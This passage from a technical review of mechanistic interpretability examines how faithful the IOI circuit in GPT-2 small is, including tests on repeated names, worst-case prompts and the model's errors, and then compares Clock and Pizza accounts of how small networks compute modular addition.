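Wang and colleagues added a second "Mary" to confuse the model but did not run the circuit on those prompts. Nainani and colleagues did. In one of their prompts, "Mary was happy" comes just before the clause in which John gives someone a drink. A longer version adds "Mary sat on a bench".

They tested 200 prompts of each kind, and later added some connections to the circuit. The table gives the average logit differences.

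| Prompts | Full model | Published circuit | With added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The published circuit would fail on the last two kinds of prompt if it followed the three-step algorithm, but it favours "Mary" on both. On prompts that mention "Mary" three times, its logit difference is 2.6 times the full model's.

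Nainani and colleagues traced this success to how the circuit was tested. The circuit includes the duplicate token heads only at the second "John", so mean ablation removes their output at the second "Mary". The later heads therefore receive information about only one repeated name, which is always the wrong answer. In the full model, S-Inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John". Standard prompts could not have revealed this problem, because they repeat only one name.

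The researchers then restored the connections that carry information from the repeated "Mary", adding 10 connections to the original 110 for the shorter prompts and 20 for the longer ones, but no new heads. For the longer prompts, this shrank the gap between circuit and model from 1.95 to 0.25. For the shorter ones, the gap barely shrank, with the circuit going from 0.60 too high to 0.50 too low. Because the researchers started from the published circuit, they were likely to keep its heads, but they also repeated the original path patching on the new prompts, and the same heads stood out.

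So the list of heads still applies to these prompts, but the three-step algorithm does not. It is still unclear what determines which repeated name the model suppresses. S-Inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, which helps explain why the model usually gets the answer right. Previous token head 2.2 favours whichever name came first, and Nainani and colleagues suggest that this head influences which name is suppressed.

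### The worst cases out of a million

A circuit can perform well on average and still fail badly on some ordinary prompts. To find such failures, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ran the IOI circuit on a million pairs of prompts in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024). Each pair had a normal IOI prompt and a prompt with three different names. Activations from the second prompt replaced all activations outside the circuit.

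They compared the circuit's next-token probabilities with the model's using the KL divergence, which is 0 if the two are identical. If the model were certain of "Mary", a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gave "Mary" a probability of 55%, and a divergence of 5.15 would mean 0.6%.

When both prompts in a pair had the same place and object, the mean divergence was 0.59 and the highest was 8.83. When the researchers paired prompts at random, the mean rose to 5.15 and the highest to 14.64. They defend the random pairing by pointing out that the published explanation does not use the place or the object, so changing them should not matter.

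The worst random pair included the prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top answer was "Tiffany", and the circuit's was "them". In the other prompt, Daniel gives a drink after Samuel and Adam went to the garden, so "them" would be a natural ending. Components outside the circuit had apparently carried enough information from that prompt to change the answer. In the ten worst matched pairs the paper lists, the circuit's answer was the subject every time.

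uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst prompts were about a kiss or a necklace, and speculated that romantic objects activate parts of the model that are otherwise dormant. However, four of the ten worst random pairs, including the very worst, were about a basketball. It is safer to conclude only that the object affects how well the circuit matches the model. The prompts used just eight objects, so there may be worse ones.

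The greater-than circuit does much better than the IOI circuit on this test. Its highest divergence on matched pairs was 0.60, and its top answer was a valid year even in the ten worst cases. But it had failed all three of Shi and colleagues' statistical tests, so the ranking of two circuits depends heavily on which test is used.

### One circuit or several?

The circuit might fail on some prompts because the model uses a different mechanism for them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) looks for such differences by tracing a separate circuit for every prompt. The method starts with the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head among them, it looks for a small set of earlier signals whose removal would stop the head from attending where it does. It then does the same for the heads that sent those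 signals.

The resulting circuits fell into clusters. In GPT-2 small, the clusters depended mainly on which name came first, and heads in different clusters received different signals. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the clusters depended more on the wording. Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the models answered correctly, so the clusters do not cover the models' mistakes.

Two circuits can have different edges and still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence from five Pythia models, using either rare or common words. The circuits' edges differed, but circuits found with one group of words also worked on the others. The study therefore recommends running each circuit on every kind of prompt before concluding that the mechanisms differ.

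Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits transfer between variants of IOI. They found a new circuit for each variant rather than testing the published 26 heads. To do this, they used EAP-IG, which estimates the effect of every edge from gradients, and kept the top 5% of edges, or about 1,600 in GPT-2 small. They then ran each circuit on another variant's prompts and compared it with that variant's own circuit. They counted a transfer as failed if the difference was larger than they would expect from the choice of test prompts.

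In GPT-2 small, circuits transferred in only one direction for six of seven pairs of variants, and in neither direction for the seventh. The seventh pair was ordinary names and letters, as in "Person X gave a drink to Person". On letters, the names circuit had a faithfulness of 0.56, compared with 0.83 for the letters circuit. On names, the letters circuit had 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the names circuit. The two circuits shared 30% of their combined edges, compared with 58% for circuits found on two halves of the same variant.

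The full results make this weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it appears. The table compares each variant's own circuit with the one found on prompts that mention the subject first.

| Variant | Model's accuracy | Own circuit | Subject-first circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject first | 99.6% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object first | 98.8% | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Letters instead of names | 99.8% | 0.83 | 0.77 |
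| Passive sentence | 94.8% | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 68.4% | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Three people | 60.8% | 0.56 | 0.68 |

On the last three variants, the subject-first circuit matches the model more closely than the circuit found on that variant. On the other two, it is only 0.04 to 0.06 worse. A single circuit therefore does reasonably well on all of them, and some transfers may have failed only because the search found a poor circuit. When Rai and colleagues ablated edges directly instead of estimating their effects, circuits for names again failed on letters and vice versa, so there is probably a real difference between those two.

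One circuit's success on two kinds of prompt does not prove that they share a mechanism either, because a search over varied prompts can combine two mechanisms without any sign of this in the score. Rai and colleagues also mixed IOI prompts with prompts from a sequence completion task. GPT-2 small's IOI circuit scored 0.24 on sequences, and its sequence circuit scored −0.47 on IOI, but a circuit found on the mixture scored 0.63 on both. Almost all of its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits.

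### How often does GPT-2 small get IOI wrong?

Reported accuracy on IOI ranges from about 80% to 99%, largely because researchers define a correct answer differently. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* had the model continue each prompt and required the first word to be the right name. GPT-2 small did so on 79.7% of 300 prompts. Under this rule, a reasonable continuation such as "the" or "her" counts as a failure. Most other studies compare only the two names, so the model is wrong only if it gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. A later study that used this comparison found 884 errors on 100,000 prompts, an accuracy of 99.1%.

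The model's failure rate also depends on the choice of prompts. In the 300-prompt study, the model failed on 93.3% of prompts in which someone gives "the keys", and on 7.5% of those with the seven other objects. An internal feature associated with cryptographic keys was far more active on the failures, which suggested that the model had confused two meanings of the word. But removing this feature did not improve accuracy on the "keys" prompts, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. In four of five samples of prompts, a different feature was most strongly associated with failure.

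### The right name where the model is wrong

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes. It considered only which of the two names the circuit and the model preferred, and measured their agreement separately on the 884 errors and on a sample of 10,000 prompts that the model got right. The circuit agreed with the model on an error only if it also preferred "John".

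The table shows results with mean ablation. Faithfulness here is the share of the gap between the fully ablated and intact models that the circuit recovers, so the published circuit's 0.956 is not directly comparable with the original 87%.

| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published by Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
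| ACDC (removes edges one by one) | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (learns which edges to keep) | about 260 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The published circuit gives the correct name on about 85% of the prompts that the model gets wrong. The model makes so few errors that the circuit still agrees with it on about 98.8% of all prompts. A rule that always answers "Mary" would agree with the model slightly more often, on 99.1% of prompts, without explaining how the model chooses a name.

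The three automated methods searched for circuits that match the model's full output, including its errors, so the circuits' low agreement with the model on errors cannot come from rewarding only correct answers. It might come from the rarity of errors, so Zhang and colleagues reran ACDC with half of the total weight on errors. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. They also found a gap between agreement on correct answers and on errors for multiple-choice science questions, even though the model had been wrong on 38% of the examples used to find that circuit.

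Another possible explanation is that the model is nearly undecided when it makes a mistake, so any small inaccuracy in the circuit changes the answer. To check this, the researchers compared errors with correct answers that had a similar difference between the two names' logits. They were able to match 805 of the 884 errors. In this comparison, the published circuit agreed with the model on 94.9% of correct answers and 14.8% of errors. Close decisions therefore explain little of the gap in agreement on IOI, although they explained more of it on the science questions.

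With resample ablation, the published circuit reproduced 40.6% of the model's errors but agreed on fewer of its correct answers (91.2%). The two figures need to appear together because a circuit that makes more mistakes overall will match more of the model's mistakes by chance.

### Adding 63 nodes

Zhang and colleagues next looked for attention heads missing from the published circuit that would restore the errors if added. They treated each head at each position in the sentence as a separate node, which gave 3,574 candidates. They used gradients to find promising additions, then tested these by adding them to the circuit. The search score rewarded agreement with the model on its errors, and penalised large circuits and any drop of more than half a percentage point in agreement on correct answers.

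The final extended circuit added 63 nodes to the original 26. It was tested on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on those errors and fell by 0.41 points, from 99.34% to 98.93%, on correct answers. It therefore matched 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its correct answers than the original circuit did. On a further 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the search was supposed to allow.

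Adding nodes could help just by making the circuit larger, so the researchers also tried random additions with a similar structure. These reproduced 17.3% to 41.3% of the errors. The extended circuit might also have gained a general preference for "John". To test this, the researchers added a constant to the subject's logit in the original circuit, chosen so that agreement on correct answers fell to the same 98.93%. This reproduced only 20.4% of the errors. The 63 nodes therefore carry information about *which* prompts the model gets wrong.

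The additions also worked with resample ablation, although the search had used mean ablation. Agreement rose from 40.9% to 60.9% on errors, and from 91.4% to 97.7% on correct answers.

### Where the wrong name comes from

Zhang and colleagues traced the 137 newly reproduced errors to find out what the original circuit had missed. In one of their examples, the model completes "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney". They found two missing computations.

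In the more common one, some of the added heads carry information about the object, such as the bone, and this changes what the S-Inhibition heads pass on from the second mention of the subject. The name movers then attend more to the subject and copy the wrong name. When the researchers patched only this altered signal into the original circuit, the circuit gave the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts.

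They also replaced the information about the object with that for "snack", leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. This restored the right answer on 107 prompts. When they repeated the replacement while holding the S-Inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Most of the object's influence therefore passes through these heads, but some does not. The experiments do not show which difference between a bone and a snack makes the model choose the wrong name.

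The second computation happens where the *correct* name appears. Five heads in the first layer (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.10), together with later MLPs, change the attention keys at that position, so name movers retrieve the name less and negative name movers retrieve it more, which lowers its logit. Patching these changed keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while patching the keys at any other position reproduced none. Two of the five heads, 0.1 and 0.10, are already in the published circuit, but only as duplicate token heads at the second mention of the subject.

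Since 120 and 35 add up to 18 more than 137, either computation alone is enough on at least 18 of the prompts. The extended circuit still misses 56 of the 225 errors, and these may have other causes.

### Should a circuit for success also explain failure?

One can reasonably argue that the circuit need not explain the model's mistakes. Wang and colleagues set out to explain how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object, which it fails to do when it makes an error. Adding everything that occasionally interferes could make a circuit almost as complicated as the model. The extension more than triples the number of nodes but improves agreement with the model on only 31 of 26,000 prompts overall. Other researchers often leave errors out on purpose. Rai and colleagues, for instance, say that circuit studies are meaningful only for behaviour that a model shows reliably.

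Zhang and colleagues argue that a circuit is meant to explain the *model's* behaviour, so when the model wrongly answers "John", the circuit should too. A circuit that answers "Mary" instead cannot help explain the mistake. They consider reproducing errors necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient, because a circuit could reach the same wrong answer in a different way from the model.

Their tracing results strengthen this argument for IOI. Most of the errors they recovered come from the published S-Inhibition heads and name movers, which respond to an input that the circuit omits. Since the same heads produce both the right and the wrong answers, an explanation of how they select between two names should include what causes the errors. The object probably influences these heads on many correct prompts too, without changing the answer. This could be one reason why the circuit's match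 with the model varied with the object in uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's test.

The argument is weaker for the failures in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. A model that continues a prompt with "the" may still assign "Mary" a higher probability than "John", and the IOI circuit was not meant to explain why a model predicts a name rather than another word.

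## What algorithm do networks trained on modular addition use?

Networks trained on modular addition place each number at an angle on several circles, and score every possible answer c by how well its angle matches that of a + b. Researchers have agreed on this since 2023, but they disagree about how a network gets from two angles to the angle of the sum. Nanda and colleagues concluded that it multiplies sines and cosines. Most later evidence suggests that it mainly adds two waves, and that the MLP does the remaining computation.

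In the formulas below, w = 2πf/n, where f is the frequency and n is the modulus. The number a sits at the angle wa. With n = 59 and f = 1, neighbouring numbers are about 6.1 degrees apart.

### Adding two angles

Nanda and colleagues described the algorithm in four steps:

1. The network converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb), for a handful of frequencies.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
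   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. The output weights turn this into a score for each possible answer c, cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct.
4. The network adds up the scores from all its frequencies.

They called this Fourier multiplication, and later researchers named it the Clock. The evidence comes mainly from the network with n = 113. When Nanda and colleagues split the vectors for the 113 numbers into waves, only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present, and later layers used five of these (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). For each of the five, the output weights use two combinations of MLP neurons, and a single wave in a + b explained 93–98% of the variance in each combination. A weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) explained 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million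 logits.

They also ablated frequencies in the logits. Removing any one of the five greatly increased the network's loss (its average error). Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, gave similar results but used different sets of three or four frequencies.

All this strongly supports the first step and the last two, but the second step has weaker support. Only two of the four attention heads multiply waves in a by waves in b, and each does so at a single frequency (35 for one, 52 for the other). The other two heads attend in opposite ways, so their products cancel and together they pass on only the sum of the two inputs' waves. The MLP must therefore compute the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42, but Nanda and colleagues did not explain how.

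### Why one frequency is not enough

At frequency 1 with n = 59, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.994, so a little noise could change the result. A higher frequency separates the correct answer from its neighbours but gives some other numbers nearly the same score. At frequency 14 with n = 113, an answer that is off by 8 scores almost as high as the correct one, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn of 113.

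| Answer | Frequency 14 | Frequency 35 | Frequency 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Off by 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | −0.418 | −0.41 |
| Off by 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | −0.651 | 1.30 |

Each frequency confuses a different set of numbers, and only the correct answer gets the full score from all of them.

### Averaging two points

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with n = 59. In one network, they fixed the attention so that it always gave both inputs equal weight. The attention heads could then no longer multiply anything, but the network still learned the task.

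They proposed that this network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. If E(a) is the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), the average is

(E(a) + E(b))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle. How far out they lie depends on the difference between a and b. The MLP then doubles the angle from w(a + b)/2 to w(a + b), which gives the logits

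|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues called this the Pizza algorithm, because the points fill the inside of the circle and the answers correspond to slices. The second part of the formula is the same as in the Clock. The first part makes the network less certain when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, since their average is then close to the centre. At a frequency of 1:

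| Sum | Difference | Angle w(a − b)/2, ignoring its sign | Extra factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 12 | 2 | 6.1° | 0.99 |
| 10 + 39 | 29 | 88.5° | 0.03 |

The factor is the same for every c, so it does not change which answer scores highest. But for 10 + 39 it shrinks the correct answer's lead to about 3% of its size, and small errors elsewhere can then outweigh that lead. Using several frequencies therefore helps a Pizza network in a second way, because the factor differs between frequencies. The constant-attention network used frequencies 3, 17 and 44, where the factor for 10 + 39 is 0.08, 0.44 and 0.39.

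The best evidence for the Pizza comes from tests that kept only one circle at a time in the network's input vectors. The Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Accuracy also fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the extra factor predicts. The network answered 32.8% of questions correctly with only one circle and 91.4% with three.

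Zhong and colleagues also developed two scores to sort networks automatically. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in each input's vector. It was 99% for the constant-attention network and 33% for a network with ordinary attention. This contrast is less informative than it looks, because a network that weights both inputs equally receives little more than their sum, so changing either one has much the same effect. Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on a − b. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. When the researchers mixed constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions, networks with little ordinary attention looked like Pizzas and those with a lot looked like Clocks. The change was fairly sharp and occurred at a higher proportion of ordinary attention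 in wider networks.

*The Clock and the Pizza* kept the circles and the final cosine but contradicted the idea that every such network multiplies angles. It examined the internals of the Clock network less closely than those of the Pizza network. Its evidence for the Clock label was mostly that the logits did not depend on a − b and that the gradients were asymmetric.

Zhong and colleagues also left many networks unexplained. The input vectors passed their test for circles in only 34% of their one-layer transformers and 6–12% of the deeper ones. In some of the others, the vectors formed a line or a three-dimensional looping curve. Plotting waves of different frequencies against one another also produces looping curves, so some of these networks may use waves too.

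### How the MLP doubles an angle

Both papers had shown what the MLP outputs by running every possible input through it. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained how the MLP produces that output in constant-attention networks with n = 59.

Each neuron responds mainly to one frequency. Apart from a factor that depends on a − b, its input is a wave, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ), whose phase φ differs between neurons. The neuron applies a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and then adds to the score of answer c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). The output phase is double the input phase, and this held almost exactly in the network Yip and colleagues studied most closely.

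Doubling the phase matters because a ReLU creates new waves. A wave without its negative half is a mixture:

ReLU(cos x) ≈ 0.32 + 0.50 cos x + 0.21 cos 2x + smaller terms

The third term has the doubled angle that the network needs. As φ goes once round the circle, the output weights go round twice, so they match only this term. The others cancel when the network adds up many neurons with evenly spread phases. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral from −π to π:

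∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

A real MLP approximates this integral by adding up the areas of rectangles under the curve, with each neuron contributing one rectangle. No neuron has to multiply a function of a by a function of b.

For the four frequencies in the main network, the approximation was off by 3–5% on average. Yip and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on the error directly from the weights, without trying every input. The limits were 48–70%, low enough to rule out a complete failure of the approximation but far above the true error. They said they did not fully understand how the rectangles' errors offset one another.

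The explanation fits most networks but not all. In 100 of 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and output. In 78 of those 100, the phase came close to doubling at every main frequency. Counting each frequency in each network separately, measured errors were below 10% in 82% of the cases the researchers checked among the 100 networks.

### A Pizza network with Clock logits

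Yip and colleagues kept the Pizza's steps, but they found that the Clock formula fit their network's logits better, even though this constant-attention network could not multiply angles in its attention heads. Across all the logits, the Clock formula had an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for the Pizza formula.

The reason is that most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. It contributes −cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)) to the logits, multiplied by some constant. This is positive when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle and the Pizza's own signal is weak, and negative when they are close together and that signal is strong. Suppose the secondary wave has a strength of 0.4, a made-up number:

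| Sum | Main factor | Secondary factor | Main + 0.4 × secondary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 12 | 0.99 | −0.98 | 0.60 |
| 10 + 39 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

The combined factor varies much less than the main one, so the logits look like those of a Clock. But when Yip and colleagues looked only at the part of the ReLU that does the doubling, the Pizza formula fitted better, with an R² of 0.99 compared with 0.85.

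Zhong and colleagues had already found these secondary waves, which they called accompanying pizzas, and given them the same formula. They thought the waves mattered little to the final answer, because the waves alone gave an accuracy of only 16.7%. They got a 99% fit for the Pizza formula by isolating one circle at a time, which would have removed the correction from the secondary waves. That probably explains most of the disagreement between the two papers, though they studied different networks. It also means that we cannot tell from a network's logits whether it multiplied angles to produce them.

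### Sets of numbers that a wave confuses

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that Clocks, Pizzas and plain MLPs all follow one general strategy. They found that the input to a typical first-layer neuron is simply one wave in a plus one wave in b:

cos(w(a − s)) + cos(w(b − t))

Here s and t are shifts that can differ between neurons. The neuron's weight on answer c follows cos(w(c − s − t)). The doubled phase that Yip and colleagues found is the special case s = t.

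This description and the one by Nanda and colleagues can both be right, even though theirs includes products such as cos(wa) cos(wb). They fitted formulas to the neurons' outputs, while McCracken and colleagues fitted the inputs, before the ReLU. The ReLU creates products, so even if a neuron's input is exactly the sum above, the best formula with products of at most two waves explains about 98.6% of the variance in its output.

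The general strategy is named after the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us split a calculation modulo a large n into smaller ones. For example, 91 is 7 × 13. If the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, the only number below 91 that fits both. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, and the answer is where the two cosets overlap.

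A prime number such as 59 cannot be split this way. McCracken and colleagues therefore defined approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that a wave can barely tell apart. At frequency 17 with n = 59, adding 7 to a number moves it by 17 × 7 = 119 steps, or two full turns plus one step. The wave has almost the same value at 22 as at 15 and 29. For the three frequencies in Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network, these are the numbers closest to 22 on each circle:

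| Frequency | Distance between neighbours on the circle | Nearest numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 41, 2, **22**, 42, 3 |
| 17 | 7 | 8, 15, **22**, 29, 36 |
| 44 | 4 | 14, 18, **22**, 26, 30 |

Only 22 is in all three rows. A real network adds up cosine scores, as in the last step of Nanda and colleagues' algorithm, instead of finding the overlap between lists. The sets are also much larger than in the table, since a wave is positive over about half of its circle.

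McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, n. When n = 59, their formula shows that four random frequencies are enough to give at least an even chance that the correct answer's score leads every other by more than a tenth of the maximum score. When n = 1,000,000, twelve are enough. Earlier studies had found three to seven frequencies in trained networks.

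To test the strategy, they trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers under many settings, then replaced the neurons' inputs with the fitted waves. In MLPs, accuracy could stay at 100% even when they did this for every neuron in every layer. In transformers, single waves in a and b were enough only for the first layer, and later layers also needed waves in a + b. When n was 66, which is 2 × 3 × 11, the networks used frequencies that correspond to exact cosets more often than others, which is the most direct evidence for a connection with the theorem.

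The unification convincingly describes what the networks have in common, but it is loose, since almost any network that combines waves at several frequencies with the right shifts would count. McCracken and colleagues compare the strategy to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures, and say that Clock and Pizza circuits might differ greatly in how they carry it out. Their paper therefore treats the Clock and the Pizza as implementations of the same strategy and doesn't refute the Clock.

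### A disc instead of a circle

In a December 2025 follow-up that makes a stronger claim, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues tested what the MLP receives from the attention layer, where the Clock and the Pizza should differ. In a Clock as Zhong and colleagues defined it, the attention layer has already added the angles, so at a frequency of 1, for example, the pairs 10 + 12 and 0 + 22 end up at the same point on the circle. In a Pizza, these pairs lie on the same line, but 0.99 and 0.39 of the way from the centre to the edge. Plotting every pair should therefore give a circle for a Clock and a filled disc for a Pizza.

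The researchers downloaded one Clock network and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In each network, they took a group of first-layer neurons with the same frequency and looked for the directions in which the neurons' inputs varied most. Two directions explained over 99% of the variance in both networks, and both plots showed a disc. The disc was expected for the Pizza, because constant attention passes on only the sum of the two inputs, but no one had reported it for the Clock before.

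They also proved when to expect a disc. If the two shifts are equal, a neuron's input can be rewritten as

cos(w(a − s)) + cos(w(b − s)) = cos(ws) × (cos(wa) + cos(wb)) + sin(ws) × (sin(wa) + sin(wb))

Every neuron at that frequency then depends on the same two numbers, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These are the coordinates of the sum of the two points, so they fill a disc. If the shifts vary independently, the neurons depend on four numbers, the separate cosines and sines of the two inputs, which form a torus (the surface of a doughnut). The researchers found a torus in MLPs that received the two inputs' vectors side by side instead of added.

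Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested how common each shape is by comparing the neurons' shifts across hundreds of networks with one hidden layer. Most neurons had nearly equal shifts in networks with either constant or ordinary attention. These two kinds of network were 0.03 apart on a measure of the difference between distributions, while each was 0.17 to 0.20 from the MLPs with side-by-side inputs. They also counted holes in the plotted shapes for 100 networks of each type and depth, to distinguish circles from discs, which have no hole. The first layer of both kinds of transformer mostly gave discs, and circles appeared in later layers. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

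### Have these results refuted the Clock?

They are good evidence against a narrow version of the Clock, in which the attention layer alone adds the angles and passes a circle to the MLP. Nanda and colleagues made a weaker claim, that the attention *and* MLP layers compute the sum together. They measured cos(w(a + b)) in the MLP's output, and that measurement is compatible with a disc at the MLP's input.

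Their description of attention even contains both algorithms. In a head that multiplies, the weight on a is roughly ½ + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)), plus a similar term with sines, and nearly all the remaining weight goes to b. If we leave out the sine term and the head's own rescaling, the head's output is

(E(a) + E(b))/2 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) × (E(a) − E(b))

The first part is the Pizza's average. The second part, when multiplied out, contains the Clock's point, (cos(w(a + b)), sin(w(a + b))), with a strength of 2α sin²(w(a − b)/2), ignoring the sign. This strength is largest when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, where the average is close to zero, so the multiplication could compensate for the Pizza's weak signal there. For the head that works at frequency 52, α is 0.29, so the strength peaks at about 0.58.

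Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found traces of the same thing. In their networks with ordinary attention, some first-layer neurons respond to a wave in a + b as well as to the separate waves in a and b. They say that attention acts as a "weak non-linear layer", too weak for all neurons to learn such waves. Trained networks therefore do perform the Clock's multiplication, but alongside the disc rather than in place of it.

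How similar the two kinds of transformer are also depends on the measure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated Zhong and colleagues' two scores on their own networks. The two kinds had overlapping results, and neither score was always enough to identify which kind of attention a network had. But on gradient symmetricity the two kinds were 0.78 apart, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe in their table as a very strong difference. Ordinary attention clearly changes the calculation, even though the neurons' shifts look nearly the same.

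The claim about what happens "in practice" also goes somewhat beyond the tests. The released Clock network has n = 59, and the new networks trained on 90% of the possible questions, whereas Nanda and colleagues' main network has n = 113 and trained on 30%. McCracken and colleagues found sums of separate waves under a wide range of settings, so a very different result for Nanda and colleagues' network is unlikely. But the strength of the multiplication could well vary with the training setup.

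The evidence fits a spectrum better than two separate algorithms. Networks with constant attention are at one end. Ordinary attention adds some multiplication, but no one has shown a trained network at the other end, where a clean circle reaches the MLP. Zhong and colleagues had suggested that hybrids exist, but they imagined some circles in a network working as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

### The view in 2026

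Papers from 2026 mostly build on the sum of two waves rather than defend the narrow Clock. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks as taking a majority vote among waves whose phases line up. Other papers prove that such designs work. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), each neuron gets two independent random phases, one for a and one for b, and its output phase is their sum. The network's probability of answering correctly approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

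That construction also shows that matching the Clock formula reveals little about a network's mechanism. If we average over all possible phases, the score for answer c is about 0.135 × cos(w(a + b − c)), without the Pizza's extra factor. The network has no attention heads and multiplies a wave in a by a wave in b only through the ReLU, yet its logits match the Clock formula exactly in the limit. This is the torus case from Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' theorem. In their trained MLPs with side-by-side inputs, the neurons' activity also hardly depended on a − b.

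The waves do not have to be smooth. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised networks almost surely reach perfect accuracy as they get wider, whether they use cosines throughout, square waves throughout, or square waves at the input and cosines at the output.

The circles are well established, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found them, but the algorithm is not yet fully understood. McCracken and colleagues say they cannot explain why a one-layer MLP uses every available frequency (29 for n = 59) when it has no learned input vectors, but only a handful when it has them or a second layer. They also don't know how many neurons each frequency needs, and they suspect that the networks may be learning something significant that everyone has missed. Some papers therefore overstate what is known. Nguyen writes that the algorithm for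 addition has been "fully reverse-engineered", citing the Clock and Pizza papers together, and *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a workshop abstract, speaks of "fully resolving this benchmark case".

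## Did the modular addition account extend to other operations?

The idea that networks use waves extended to other operations more easily than the explanation of how they combine those waves. In 2023 and 2024, three teams studied the same kind of small network, trained to combine permutations, and proposed three different mechanisms. The third team used its account to prove that nearly half of its networks are at least 95% accurate, and found that many of the others work differently. Networks trained on modular multiplication do addition on a reordered list of numbers, so it is hard to see how they work by looking for waves in the usual order.

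### Shuffles, cosets and representations

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into an element of the set. The rule must be associative, so (*ab*)*c* equals *a*(*bc*). One element must leave every element unchanged when combined with it, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards also form a group, a permutation group called S5. You combine two shuffles by doing one after the other, and the order matters. With three cards, swapping the first two and then the last two turns ABC into BCA, but doing those swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

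A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one. Combining all its elements with one fixed element gives a coset, and the cosets divide the whole group into blocks of equal size. With three cards, the shuffles that leave C in last place form a subgroup:

| Where C ends up | Shuffles |
|---|---|
| Last (the subgroup) | ABC, BAC |
| Middle | ACB, BCA |
| First | CAB, CBA |

In S5, grouping the shuffles by where one particular card ends up gives five cosets of 24 shuffles each. The 60 even shuffles, which take an even number of swaps, form another subgroup, and the 60 odd shuffles are its other coset.

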